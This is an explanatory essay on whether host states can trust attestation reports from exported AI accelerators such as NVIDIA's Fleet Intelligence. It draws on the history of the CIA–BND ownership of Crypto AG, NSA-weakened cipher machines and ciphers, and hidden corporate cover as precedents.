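# Crypto AG and the 5G vendor bans as precedents for distrusting foreign-controlled hardware

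## What a host state is asked to believe about an imported chip

Countries that buy computing or network equipment from abroad have to decide how far to trust the firm that built it and the government that firm answers to. AI chips have made this decision more pressing. Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips called accelerators, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and one American company, NVIDIA, dominates their design. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions, so the US government wants to be able to check on chips after they have left the country. The checks would run inside data centres in other countries, on hardware that the people there did not design and cannot easily open.

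On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPU capacity, known as "neoclouds", will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the company had until then opposed tighter controls. Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that three days after the announcement Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

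Congress may turn checks of this kind into law. The original Chip Security Act would have made chip companies build in a way to verify location before export (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, accepts periodic on-site audits, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Negotiators are considering the bill for the annual defence act, whose final text is due in December 2026. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's sponsors says NVIDIA staff privately said that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip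 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

One smuggling case shows why regulators want reports from the chips themselves. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. An inspection only confirms where chips are that day, so they would be much harder to move unnoticed if they had to respond to queries every day.

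Here, "host state" means the country where the chips are located, and "exporter" means the company that supplies them together with the government that can direct it. The exporter wants signed reports from the host's data centres and promises that those reports will omit certain information.

### How attestation works

In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement about its identity, software, settings or activity, and a remote party, called the verifier, checks it.

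Attestation depends on keys. An encryption key is a long number used to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can recover the original. Guessing the key would take too long to be practical. Many systems use pairs of keys, in which the owner keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. The holder of a private key can also use it to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature belongs to that message and could only have been made with that private key.

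An imported chip also depends on firmware, the low-level software inside a device. Firmware starts the hardware, manages its power and memory, and loads the software that runs next. The manufacturer usually writes and signs the firmware and supplies updates for years after the sale, and most owners never look at it.

In its simplest form the procedure runs like this:

1. At manufacture, the maker puts a private key into the chip, in circuitry meant never to release it, and records the matching public key. The part of the chip that holds this key and the first code to run is the root of trust, because every later check depends on it.
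2. When the chip starts, it puts its firmware through a hash function, which boils a file of any size down to a short number of fixed length. Change one character of the file and a completely different number comes out. Engineers call the result a measurement.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the measurement and the random number together, so that nobody can pass off yesterday's report as today's.
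4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, and compares the measurement with the value that the genuine firmware ought to give.

The chip computes *m* = *H*(*F*), where *F* is the firmware and *H* is the hash function, and signs *m* together with the random number. The verifier accepts if the signature is valid and *m* equals a reference value *m*\*.

Fleet Intelligence follows this pattern closely. As NVIDIA describes it to developers, a small program on the customer's server, the agent, collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates that trace back to an NVIDIA root of trust. The agent sends them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. It works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs; the older Hopper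 generation gets monitoring without attestation.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the scheme in internet engineers' standard terms: an attester produces the evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result. Here the attester is a chip that NVIDIA designed, the verifier is a service that NVIDIA runs, and one of the relying parties is a bureau of the US government. The host state has no role in the scheme, although the chip, the electricity and the data are all on its territory.

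A firmware measurement cannot show where a chip is, so the leading proposals use a "ping", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer as long as the signing key has stayed inside the chip. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that NVIDIA's service estimates location from this kind of delay, about as accurately as guessing from an internet address.

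Reports on what chips are doing are further off. A verifier might want to confirm that a certain model produced a certain output. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes using a trusted execution environment for this, a sealed area of a processor that can attest to the code running inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that using these environments on AI accelerators to enforce rules still needs research and development. It adds that any such system faces the difficulty of giving enough evidence of compliance while protecting commercial and national-security secrets.

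Property-based attestation is the proposed solution. The chip proves one stated fact about itself or its work, such as that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computation, and the verifier never receives the data, code or model behind that fact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how chips could sign certificates of this kind, and reports that a limited version already exists as open-source software.

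### What the exporter promises

The host state is asked to believe that the report will show the agreed fact and nothing else about its data, models or users. CNAS says a location check's ping would not reveal the chip's precise position or anything about how anyone is using it. More generally, CNAS holds that well-designed mechanisms need no back doors or secret monitoring of users.

A backdoor is a deliberate, hidden weakness or function that gives a chosen party access the owner has not agreed to. It might be a flaw in a cipher that only its designer knows how to exploit, or a command that makes a device output the contents of its memory. A kill switch lets someone disable the hardware remotely. NVIDIA has compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

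That comparison comes from NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company published in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator had summoned it over alleged security risks, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported. The paper states flatly that NVIDIA's chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and never will. When NVIDIA announced its fleet-monitoring software that December, it repeated the denial and added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. The software was to be optional, and customers would install it themselves. It could read from the machine but not change anything, and NVIDIA would publish the agent's source code. Less than a year later, the company made the tool compulsory for one class of foreign customer. The tracking is done in software, so this does not make the earlier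 statement about the hardware false, but a host reading the 2025 announcement would have learned little about the terms it would face in 2026.

### What the host has to judge

The exporter's promise bundles together several claims, and the evidence for one may be worth very little for another.

The host is asked to believe that the chip's location report is accurate. It has its own reasons to care, because a false reading could cut off the supply of chips to its data centres. This is also the claim that outsiders can check most easily, because the cryptography is standard and the speed of light is the same for everybody. Much then depends on who runs the servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, favours a centralised ping system backed by physical inspections. It recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the system,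 to avoid conflicts of interest. The host would still be dealing with an operator that the exporter's government had approved.

An accurate report can also contain more than the host agreed to share. Some of the extra data is sent openly. Along with the attestation result, the Fleet Intelligence agent streams readings on power, temperature, errors, network links and how busy each GPU is, and NVIDIA collects what it calls anonymous signals about faults from every installation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, argues that chips already send out so much data about their temperature and power use that location is a small addition. A host might instead worry about the data already being sent, since an hour-by-hour record of how hard several thousand GPUs are working would probably be enough to show when a large training run began and ended.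 The operator can check what the agent sends by reading its source code and writing sample output to a local file, but this would not reveal data hidden inside an ordinary-looking signature, which cryptographers call a subliminal channel.

Attestation helps the host least in judging what the chip does apart from reporting. When *m* equals *m*\*, the verifier knows that the chip is running its manufacturer's firmware unaltered, but not whether that firmware contains a function the host would object to. If NVIDIA shipped a kill switch in its official firmware, every affected chip would pass the daily check.

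The features that make a chip good at attestation can also make it harder for a host state to examine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that trusted execution environments protect code and data even from the owner of the hardware. This is useful to a bank that rents GPUs from a data centre it does not trust, but it also means that a host state's engineers cannot inspect some of the code and data on machines in its own buildings.

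Advocates of these mechanisms acknowledge the danger. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that careless implementation could give governments a way to increase surveillance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that the parties to an international agreement may have no overseer they all trust with a detailed view of their AI programmes, and proposes open-source, auditable hardware as the remedy. The accelerators that host states are buying today do not meet that description.

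### Why past conduct comes into it

A host state cannot settle these matters by inspecting the chip. An advanced accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, its firmware generally arrives as machine code without the source, and a later update can make an inspection's findings out of date. Testing shows only what a device did during the test, so it can miss a function that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal.

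Buyers therefore rely on what suppliers have done before and what governments have made suppliers do. NVIDIA also argues from history. Its 2025 post cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993 as strong encryption with a built-in means of government access, and which researchers found to be flawed. NVIDIA concludes that backdoors are bad engineering and that a sensible company would not build one. A foreign ministry could read the same episode as evidence that an American agency once wanted a backdoor in commercial hardware and got as far as producing the chip. But Clipper's designers announced the access, so Clipper is a poor guide to cases where a supplier denies that any access exists.

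Two other episodes come closer to the host's position. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. They rigged machines so that they could read the customers' messages. More recently, several Western governments have shut the equipment makers Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G networks, largely because the companies answer to the Chinese state. These governments did not have to prove that the equipment contained a backdoor.

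An exporter promises that a chip's attestation reports reveal the agreed fact and nothing else. A host state that fully believes this will install the chips and allow the reports, while one that doesn't believe it at all will refuse the chips, or refuse the reports and probably lose the chips anyway. Most hosts will want something in between, and will need a reason for how much they discount the promise. The question is how far Crypto AG and the 5G exclusions justify discounting it.

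## How Crypto AG's machines were made readable

Crypto AG opened in the Swiss town of Zug in 1952, and in the 1970s it was the preferred supplier for 80 to 90% of the world cipher equipment market. That estimate comes from Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a technical account that draws on internal CIA and BND documents. Journalists obtained the documents and reported on them in 2020, with technical advice from the museum's Paul Reuvers and Marc Simons. In the documents, a machine is "readable" if the agencies could decrypt its messages and "unreadable" otherwise.

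Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system* explains that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which did most of the mathematics, usually weakened a cipher just enough that it could barely break it with its own supercomputers. The agency assumed that nobody else had comparable ones. Reading messages this way took more work than using a master key would have.

### How a keystream works, and how it fails

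Most of the machines discussed here use a short secret key to compute a keystream, a long run of symbols that looks random. The machine adds the keystream to the message one symbol at a time. When the symbols are bits, the addition is modulo 2, so 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. For a message bit *p* and the matching keystream bit *k*, the machine sends *c* = *p* + *k*. The receiver, who has the same machine and key, generates the same *k* and adds it to *c*. Since *k* + *k* is always 0, the result is *p*.

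Nobody can break such a cipher if the keystream is truly random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. The one-time tape works this way, but it requires shipping reels of tape to every embassy. Computing the keystream from a short key avoids shipping the tape but gives a codebreaker two ways to attack the cipher.

If the keystream restarts partway through the traffic, two stretches of message share the same *k*. Adding the two intercepted stretches cancels the key: (*p*₁ + *k*) + (*p*₂ + *k*) = *p*₁ + *p*₂. The codebreaker then guesses a phrase likely to be in the first stretch and adds it to this sum. If the guess is right, the result is legible text from the second stretch.

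Alternatively, the keystream may be predictable. Official messages are full of stock headings and titles. A codebreaker who knows what one part of a message says can combine those words with the intercepted text to recover the keystream for that part. If the rest of the keystream can be worked out from it, the codebreaker can read the whole message.

Electronic machines made their keystreams with shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding one bit, and the key sets the starting bits. At each step the bits move one place left, the leftmost bit becomes the next bit of keystream, and the sum of certain cells fills the gap on the right. The designer's choice of which cells to sum is called the feedback.

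A register has four cells, *a b c d*, and starts at 1000. The table shows eight steps under each of two choices of feedback, *a* + *b* and *a* + *c*.

| Step | Cells with *a* + *b* | Output | Cells with *a* + *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1 | 1000 | 1 |
| 2 | 0001 | 0 | 0001 | 0 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0 | 0010 | 0 |
| 4 | 0100 | 0 | 0101 | 0 |
| 5 | 1001 | 1 | 1010 | 1 |
| 6 | 0011 | 0 | 0100 | 0 |
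| 7 | 0110 | 0 | 1000 | 1 |
| 8 | 1101 | 1 | 0001 | 0 |

With *a* + *c*, the register returns to 1000 after six steps and keeps repeating 100010. With *a* + *b*, it passes through all fifteen settings other than 0000 before it returns to 1000, producing 100010011010111. The first six bits are the same, so a customer who saw only those could not tell the good register from the bad one. The starting position also matters, because the *a* + *c* register repeats after three steps if it starts at 0110.

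Real registers are much longer. One with 64 cells and well-chosen feedback runs for about 18 billion billion steps before repeating, which is too long for a customer to observe.

A keystream with a long cycle can still be unsafe. Over its full cycle, the *a* + *b* register puts out eight 1s and seven 0s, and every four-bit pattern except 0000 appears exactly once, so a test that counts patterns would show very little wrong. But suppose a codebreaker knows the feedback rule, intercepts 0100, and knows that those four bits of the message were 1100. Adding them gives a keystream of 1000, which is the entire contents of the register at that moment, so the codebreaker can calculate every later bit of the keystream.

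Designers avoid this by combining several registers and passing the bits through more complicated functions. It is then mathematically hard to tell whether the combination is strong, and the person who chose the feedback may know when the buyer does not.

### Withheld machines and doctored manuals

The agencies began by restricting sales, without altering the machines. Boris Hagelin, Crypto AG's founder, had an unwritten understanding with American codebreakers in the 1950s, and in 1960 he signed an agreement with the CIA that limited which countries could buy his strong machines. NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy any machine, and a chart set out what he could sell to other countries.

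Hagelin stopped advertising the CX-52, his best mechanical machine, south of the Mexican border. Brazil had already bought a version that took its keystream from a random tape and was in theory unbreakable. He persuaded the Brazilians to swap it for a readable one.

Withholding machines works only while the seller cooperates. By 1957, before the written agreement, Hagelin had grown tired of American restrictions and unsold stock. Crypto Museum records that he covertly sold 347 CX machines to countries on the denied list.

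The instruction manuals provided another way to make the machines readable. A well-configured CX-52 was close to unbreakable, but some wheel settings gave a short cycle, as 0110 does in the toy register. In 1963 the NSA and CIA agreed to rewrite the manuals so that different customers would get a different understanding of secure operation. The doctored versions gave guidelines for "proper" use that led the operator to a short cycle. An engineer who took such a machine apart would have found nothing wrong with it, because the weakness came from the instructions.

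### The CX-52M and the H-460

Around 1965, Peter Jenks of the NSA found a way to build the weakness into the machine itself. He altered the CX-52 so that it always produced a long but predictable cycle. In the toy example, this amounts to replacing the six-step register with the fifteen-step one, whose remaining symbols can be worked out from a few recovered ones. Hagelin knew about the weakness but kept quiet while Crypto AG sold the altered machine as a more secure model, the CX-52M, and customers ordered it in quantity.

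The advertising was partly true, because the short cycles were gone. A customer who had heard about the old fault and tested for it would have found it fixed.

Under the 1960 agreement, the agencies could keep strong machines away from certain countries, but those countries might then buy from another maker. Once the agencies could read messages from machines that looked strong, those machines could be sold to anyone.

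Jenks then applied the idea to electronics, working out how to build a shift register whose output looked random but which the NSA could exploit with expensive purpose-built machines. The NSA delivered this logic to Crypto AG in March 1965 for the company's first electronic model, the H-460. The factory's engineers had almost no experience of electronics, and the H-460 reached the market only in 1970. The Italian Army ordered 280 and sent back the first 82 because they kept failing. West Germany's cipher authority, the ZfCh, reviewed the design and hired Siemens to repair it, and a corrected model came out in 1972.

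By November 1972 the BND owned half of Crypto AG and German experts had examined the machine to fix it, but they were still asking the NSA how to break it. The NSA refused to tell them. The following spring an NSA official agreed to, on condition that nobody wrote anything down. This suggests that a national cipher authority that had the full design and knew a weakness existed could not find it quickly, though it does not prove that the Germans could never have found it on their own.

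In 1976, Italian and Egyptian users noticed that the H-460's cipher was weak, and its logic had to be redesigned again. Crypto AG gave each customer its own improved version. The NSA could still read messages encrypted with any of them, but needed more computing to do so.

### The HC-500 series and its replacement chips

The HC-500 series moved the cipher into software. The NSA supplied the algorithm, which Jenks had again designed, and Motorola implemented it for the 6800, one of its early microprocessors. Crypto AG put the first 30 machines on the market in early 1977. Jenks meant the design to last at least twenty years.

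It lasted two. In February 1979 Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who knew nothing of the agencies' role, found that he could break the machines with 100 characters of known plaintext, about the length of one sentence. According to Crypto Museum, he probably got the idea at a seminar by Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. The company had already sold more than 1,700 machines.

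Another NSA mathematician, Dave Frasier, wrote a fix. For the portable HC-520, it consisted of three memory chips, which a skilled engineer had to solder onto the processor board in place of the old ones. The new chips defeated Spörndli's attack and kept the machine's messages readable, though the NSA and the ZfCh now had to work considerably harder to read them. Mengia Caflisch, a second engineer who did not know the secret, broke the repaired algorithm too. In 1981 Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician the agencies had recruited for the purpose, supplied another replacement. It withstood even an advanced attack using known text, but was as exploitable by the agencies as before.

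These chips are the closest equivalent in the Crypto AG case to a firmware update. Each one fixed a fault that the customer could test for, but kept the hidden weakness in a form that was harder to find. Installing the chip was sensible, because without it an outsider could break the cipher with one known sentence, but the NSA could still read the traffic afterwards.

Caflisch also designed a cipher that the NSA could not break, for the HC-740 data encryptor. The NSA hurried to produce a chip that would make the machine's messages readable, but 50 machines were too far along in production to change. The agencies allowed their sale because the buyers were banks. The same factory could therefore produce strong and weak machines under one model name by using different chips.

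### The CSE-280, which sent its own key

In the early 1970s, Crypto AG introduced the CSE-280, a voice encryptor that the ZfCh helped design. Each transmission began with a preamble, a short signal that synchronised the receiver with the sender. The designers hid the key in this preamble, so anyone who knew where to look could reconstruct the whole key and listen to the rest of the transmission.

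Peter Frutiger, the head of development, eventually understood how the machines were made readable. In 1976 the Syrian army noticed as well, and Frutiger gave the Syrians a fix that made the device unbreakable. This infuriated the NSA, and he lost his job over it.

Crypto Museum says the CSE-280 was the only Crypto AG machine that sent out its keys in this crude way, although press reports in the 1990s suggested that they all did. A related trick was used in the T-1000/CA, a Siemens teleprinter with a cipher developed with Philips. Redundancy in its encrypted preamble gave the attacker a set of equations that had to be solved an enormous number of times, and Dutch naval codebreakers helped develop a special chip to do this.

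The CSE-280 is the most awkward of these machines for attestation because it carried a secret out of the device in a part of the signal that had a legitimate technical purpose and that every user expected to see. A subliminal channel in a chip's signed report would do the same. The other machines leaked nothing and were merely easier to break than they looked.

### How much the agencies could read

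Crypto Museum reproduces decryption rates for about 1980 from the agencies' histories. Each rate is a share of the traffic that the NSA had intercepted from one kind of machine.

| Machines | Share the NSA could read |
|---|---|
| Older mechanical Hagelin machines (C-36, M-209, C-446, C-52) | 82% |
| CX-52 | 50% |
| Electronic machines whose design the agencies had influenced | 96% |
| New machines from Gretag, a Swiss rival | 7% |

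The figures cover only messages the NSA intercepted, and they come from agencies describing their own success. Even so, the gap between 96% for Crypto AG and 7% for Gretag is hard to dismiss. Gretag built its machines in the same country during the same years, and a BND officer wrote that it sought the same customers. Other differences between the two firms' machines and users must account for part of the gap, but Gretag's record shows that a commercial maker could build machines whose messages the NSA mostly could not read.

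The NSA could read most of the traffic from the old mechanical machines without rigging them, because they were weak and people used them carelessly. Governments that replaced them with modern electronic models from Crypto AG, presumably for better security, on average made their traffic easier to read.

In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of all the cipher messages it intercepted, across all makes of machine, and the histories estimate that without Crypto AG it would have read 29% at most. The share could be higher for individual targets. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, between 80 and 90% of Iran's traffic.

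### Devices that outsiders have taken apart

Most knowledge of the weaknesses in Crypto AG's machines comes from the agencies' files and former employees. Outsiders have extracted and tested the software from some other equipment of the period, which gives independent evidence of how the NSA weakened such machines.

The PX-1000 was a pocket terminal for sending text over the telephone, made by a small Amsterdam firm called Text Lite. It encrypted messages with DES, a published American standard with a 56-bit key that was thought strong at the time. The NSA intervened when Philips began selling the device in 1983. Crypto Museum's *PX-1000Cr algorithm* reports that Philips sold the whole stock of 12,000 units to the Americans for 16.6 million guilders and released a new version, the PX-1000Cr, which used a cipher that the NSA supplied.

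The new cipher ran on four shift registers of 27, 29, 31 and 32 bits, with non-linear functions on top. It was an improvement on paper, but only 32 of its 64 key bits turned out to make a difference. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of possible keys, so losing 32 bits makes a search about 4.3 billion times shorter. Crypto Museum calculates that if trying every 64-bit key took a year, trying every 32-bit key would take 0.007 seconds.

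The device also reveals part of its keystream. It uses seven-bit characters, so one bit in each encrypted byte directly exposes a keystream bit, and every message begins with the same character. In late 2021 the programmer Stefan Marsiske fed the algorithm to a program that solves systems of logical equations. He could recover the full key from 17 characters of encrypted text, with no known plaintext, in four seconds on an ordinary laptop. The same method does not break DES, according to Crypto Museum's *NSA algorithm broken by Stef* (2022). Nobody outside the NSA knows what method its codebreakers used in the 1980s, when the work a modern laptop does in four seconds would have required a great deal of computing.

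Crypto Museum's *UA-8295* describes the second device as a rugged message terminal that Nokia developed for radio and telephone use and Philips sold from 1984. It also used DES at first. In 1985 the NSA gave Philips an alternative that it described as "stronger-than-DES", and Philips quietly shipped it in new units under the old model number.

Crypto Museum's *SBT algorithm* describes how the NSA disassembled Nokia's software and replaced the DES routines with its own. The altered terminal shows the same version number when it starts, and its memory chips have the same checksums, the short sums that engineers use to confirm that a chip holds the right program. Crypto Museum attributes the match to filler bytes that the NSA chose to make the sums agree. *Description of the NSA manipulated SBT algorithm* (Marsiske, writing as stf, 2024) also reports a changed constant in what seems to be the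 terminal's own checksum routine, so the NSA may have altered that check too. An owner can tell the two versions apart by typing in a key of fifteen As. The terminal replies with a four-letter check group, which is KPOD if it contains DES and JJDI if it contains the NSA's cipher.

Attestation against the hash of Nokia's original would have caught this swap, because nobody can choose filler bytes that make the NSA version match a modern hash. It would not have helped if Philips had issued a new reference value for the NSA version.

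The cipher itself has several weaknesses. A key of fifteen characters from a set of forty has nearly 80 bits, but stf shows that the terminal immediately reduces it to a 56-bit key for each message. The terminal also mixes in a number to vary the keystream between messages, but that number can take only 4,096 values. Among about 75 messages under one key, two will probably share that number and therefore a keystream, which again gives the codebreaker *p*₁ + *p*₂.

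Fifty-six bits is also the length of a DES key, so the shortened key alone does not make the terminal weaker than the original. Maatje and Stevens (2026), in *Forensic Cryptanalysis of the Backdoored UA-8295 Message Terminal*, set out to establish how the NSA designed the backdoor and for which attack. Maatje had also published an attack program under the name StijnM1, in *Unwind Attack for SBT cipher*, which exploits the weak interaction between the paths that different bytes take through the cipher. A sound cipher mixes its bits so thoroughly that an attacker has to guess the whole key at once. If parts of the cipher barely affect each other, an attacker can work on them more or less separately, and two 28-bit searches take a tiny fraction of the time of one 56-bit search.

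The NSA's description of the cipher lists changes a customer could request. A government could have its own substitution tables and its own rearrangements of bits and bytes, unknown to other users. These changes would naturally have made the customer feel safer, but would not have affected the NSA's ability to break the resulting cipher.

Weakened ciphers later appeared in public standards. GEA-1, a cipher from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), protected mobile data in the early 2000s. It has three shift registers and a 64-bit key. *Intentional Flaw in GPRS Encryption Algorithm GEA-1* (Schneier, 2021) reports that researchers found that loading the key into those particular registers reduces its effective length to 40 bits, a coincidence they call "highly unlikely to occur by chance". Their argument is based on probability, and no document or confession supports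 it. The successor, GEA-2, does not have the same flaw, which somewhat strengthens the argument.

TEA1 was undoubtedly weakened on purpose. It is one of the ciphers for TETRA, a radio system that police, emergency services and armies use in more than 100 countries. All the TETRA ciphers had specified keys of 80 bits, but in 2021 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue discovered that TEA1, the one approved for export and civilian users, cuts its key internally to 32 bits. The firm's researchers broke the cipher in one minute on an ordinary laptop and in twelve hours on a laptop from 1998. According to iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms*, an attacker can also use a cracked TEA1 key to decrypt traffic under a stronger cipher when a network supports both.

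ETSI denied that this was a backdoor. *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* (Schneier, 2023) quotes its reply that national security agencies had helped to specify the standard and that export controls determined the strength of the encryption. Schneier answered that this is the definition of a backdoor. ETSI has a point, since governments openly limited the strength of exported ciphers in the 1990s. But a buyer who read "80 bits" in the specification could not know that the limit had been applied to the product they bought, and TEA1 resembles the PX-1000Cr because of this concealment.

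### What ordinary tests missed

Nearly all of these designs would have passed a careful customer's normal checks. The CX-52M had a long cycle, the PX-1000Cr had a longer key than the model it replaced, and the UA-8295 displayed the right version number. Statistical tests look for patterns in the output, and a keystream can pass them but still be easy to compute for someone who knows how it was built.

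Most of the people who found the weaknesses had the complete algorithm and were trying to break it. Spörndli and Caflisch had it because they worked for the manufacturer. Marsiske and Maatje worked from the contents of old memory chips, with the benefit of decades of additional theory and computing power. Owning the device was not enough. Anyone could have bought Text Lite's PX-1000Cr terminal from 1984 onwards, and its memory was unprotected, but nobody published a break until 2022.

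The weaknesses planted in Crypto AG's machines exposed customers to the agencies responsible and to any other state with good enough mathematicians. During the Falklands War of 1982, the NSA refused to help Britain with Argentina's ciphers, so the Dutch navy, which had worked out how to read Crypto AG machines, shared its methods with Britain instead.

By the late 1980s the NSA knew that it was becoming harder to write exploitable algorithms that would survive academic scrutiny. But researchers can only scrutinize algorithms they have access to. ETSI kept the TETRA ciphers secret, and users relied on the system for some 25 years before a small Dutch company obtained the algorithms and measured their effective key length.

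## How the ownership stayed hidden and why customers kept buying

Most of Crypto AG's customers could not find the weaknesses in their machines by testing them, so they had to judge the company instead. It seemed safe because it was Swiss, Switzerland belonged to neither Cold War bloc, and Hagelin's machines had a long record. More than 120 countries bought from it. The CIA owned half of the company for 24 years and all of it for another 24.

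### From an unwritten understanding to a purchase

The American connection began with a friendship between Boris Hagelin and William Friedman, the best-known American codebreaker of his generation. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, date their agreement to a dinner at a Washington club in 1951, and say it included as much as $700,000 to compensate Hagelin for lost sales. But Reuvers and Simons (2015), in *The Gentleman's Agreement*, found from declassified papers that American officials rejected Friedman's proposal twice that year and rejected another version in December 1953. Some officials did not want to give Hagelin a list of countries he must not sell to, because it would have revealed the NSA's targets. Despite these rejections, Hagelin mostly kept his side of the bargain.

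In February 1955 Friedman spent a week at Hagelin's home in Zug and proposed a new version of the deal that included no payment. Hagelin accepted immediately. When Friedman offered to have the head of the NSA confirm the deal by letter, Hagelin said he wanted nothing on paper, so an auditor reading the company's contracts that year would have found no trace of it. Friedman was already using his home address and private stationery for their letters so that NSA envelopes would not attract attention in a small European town.

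The CIA's 1960 agreement with the company was more businesslike. It ran for five years and then came up for review annually, according to Dobson's *Operation Rubicon: Germany as an intelligence 'Great Power'?* (2020). Dover and Aldrich put Hagelin's income from it at nearly a million dollars a year.

This worked only while Hagelin ran the firm, and by 1966 he was thinking of retiring. His son Bo was the obvious heir, but the Americans thought Bo would sell to the highest bidder. French intelligence then proposed that France and West Germany buy the company together. Hagelin would not go ahead without American approval, and the Americans refused to go into business with the French. Dobson writes that the NSA was reluctant to buy because it thought most of the customers were too unsophisticated to protect their messages, whatever machine they used. The CIA and the BND disagreed, and in June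 1970 each bought half the company. *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) gives the price as $5.75 million.

### The layers of cover

Hagelin had already built part of the cover to save tax. In the 1950s Marxer & Goop, a law firm in Liechtenstein, helped him run his affairs through shell companies. *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (Nehring, 2020) reports that the BND also used a Liechtenstein law firm to register the ownership after the sale. The company's shares were bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificates, so no register has to name the owner and ownership can be transferred by handing over the certificates.

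Journalists could still find some names. Der Spiegel's *Wer ist der befugte Vierte?* (1996) reported that in 1982 Eugen Freiberger, a director who lived in Munich, held all but six of the 6,000 shares. Josef Bauer, who joined the board in 1970, said he had been acting for Siemens as a tax agent. The company preferred to talk about a foundation that Hagelin had set up, and said the foundation put it in the best position to remain independent.

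Siemens was meant to be Crypto AG's official owner. Wilhelm Göing of the West German cipher authority, the ZfCh, suggested this in 1969 to hide the intelligence services' involvement. Siemens backed out shortly before the purchase, and the West German government took its place. But Siemens kept a 5% licence fee and a seat on Crypto AG's advisory council, and Heinz Wagner, who became chief executive in 1976, was a former Siemens manager. Wagner admitted he knew nothing about cryptology, so the NSA trained him before he started.

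Because of these ties, anyone who doubted that Crypto AG was an independent Swiss firm would find Siemens, a large German electronics company with ordinary commercial reasons to be involved. *CRYPTO AG* (Madsen, 1998) quotes a former Siemens director who called the firm a "secret Siemens daughter". A former finance director of Crypto AG came closer to the truth when he said that it belonged to the Federal Republic of Germany, which owned it jointly with the United States.

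Engineers needed a different explanation, because finished algorithms kept arriving from outside the company. Management told them the designs came through a consulting arrangement with Siemens. Americans also appeared as consultants. Nora Mackabee, an NSA cryptographer, attended a meeting in August 1975 about a new prototype, and a Motorola engineer who worked with her thought she was a consultant. A company memorandum listed her affiliation only as "IA".

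Dobson says that at first only three people on the company's side knew about the agencies' involvement: Hagelin, his son and the general manager, Sture Nyberg. In 2008 Oskar Stürzinger, the former chief engineer, told Reuvers and Simons that the NSA's visits had made him uneasy and that he had sometimes had to stay out of the room. It later emerged that he too had known all along.

Many of the others guessed that something was wrong. Jürg Spörndli, the engineer who broke the HC-500 cipher in 1979, worked out that the NSA was ordering changes through German intermediaries. Madsen quotes him as saying that he adapted quickly because he thought it was better to let the United States see what dictators were doing. He later came to see this as imperialism. Another engineer put technical documents in a bank safe and went to the federal prosecutors in Bern. They talked to him many times, then broke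 off contact, and he never learned the result.

### What happened when somebody complained

Crypto AG's standard response to suspicious customers was to explain the problem away or sell them an upgrade, which was usually no more secure, according to Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring in *Operation Rubicon: the most successful intelligence heist of the 20th Century*. It responded this way to Italy and Egypt in 1976 over the H-460. Egypt had already set university mathematicians to work on its own ciphers in 1975, specifically to protect its messages from the United States, yet it still had contracts with Crypto AG in the mid-1990s.

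Argentina complained in 1979 and summoned the company's engineers repeatedly over the years. The NSA and the BND approved each fix. During the Falklands War of 1982, the British read Argentine messages, and a former Foreign Office minister, Ted Rowlands, said publicly that Britain had penetrated Argentina's diplomatic codes. Afterwards Kjell-Ove Widman, the mathematician the agencies had recruited, flew to Buenos Aires. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old voice scrambler but that their main cipher machine was still unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

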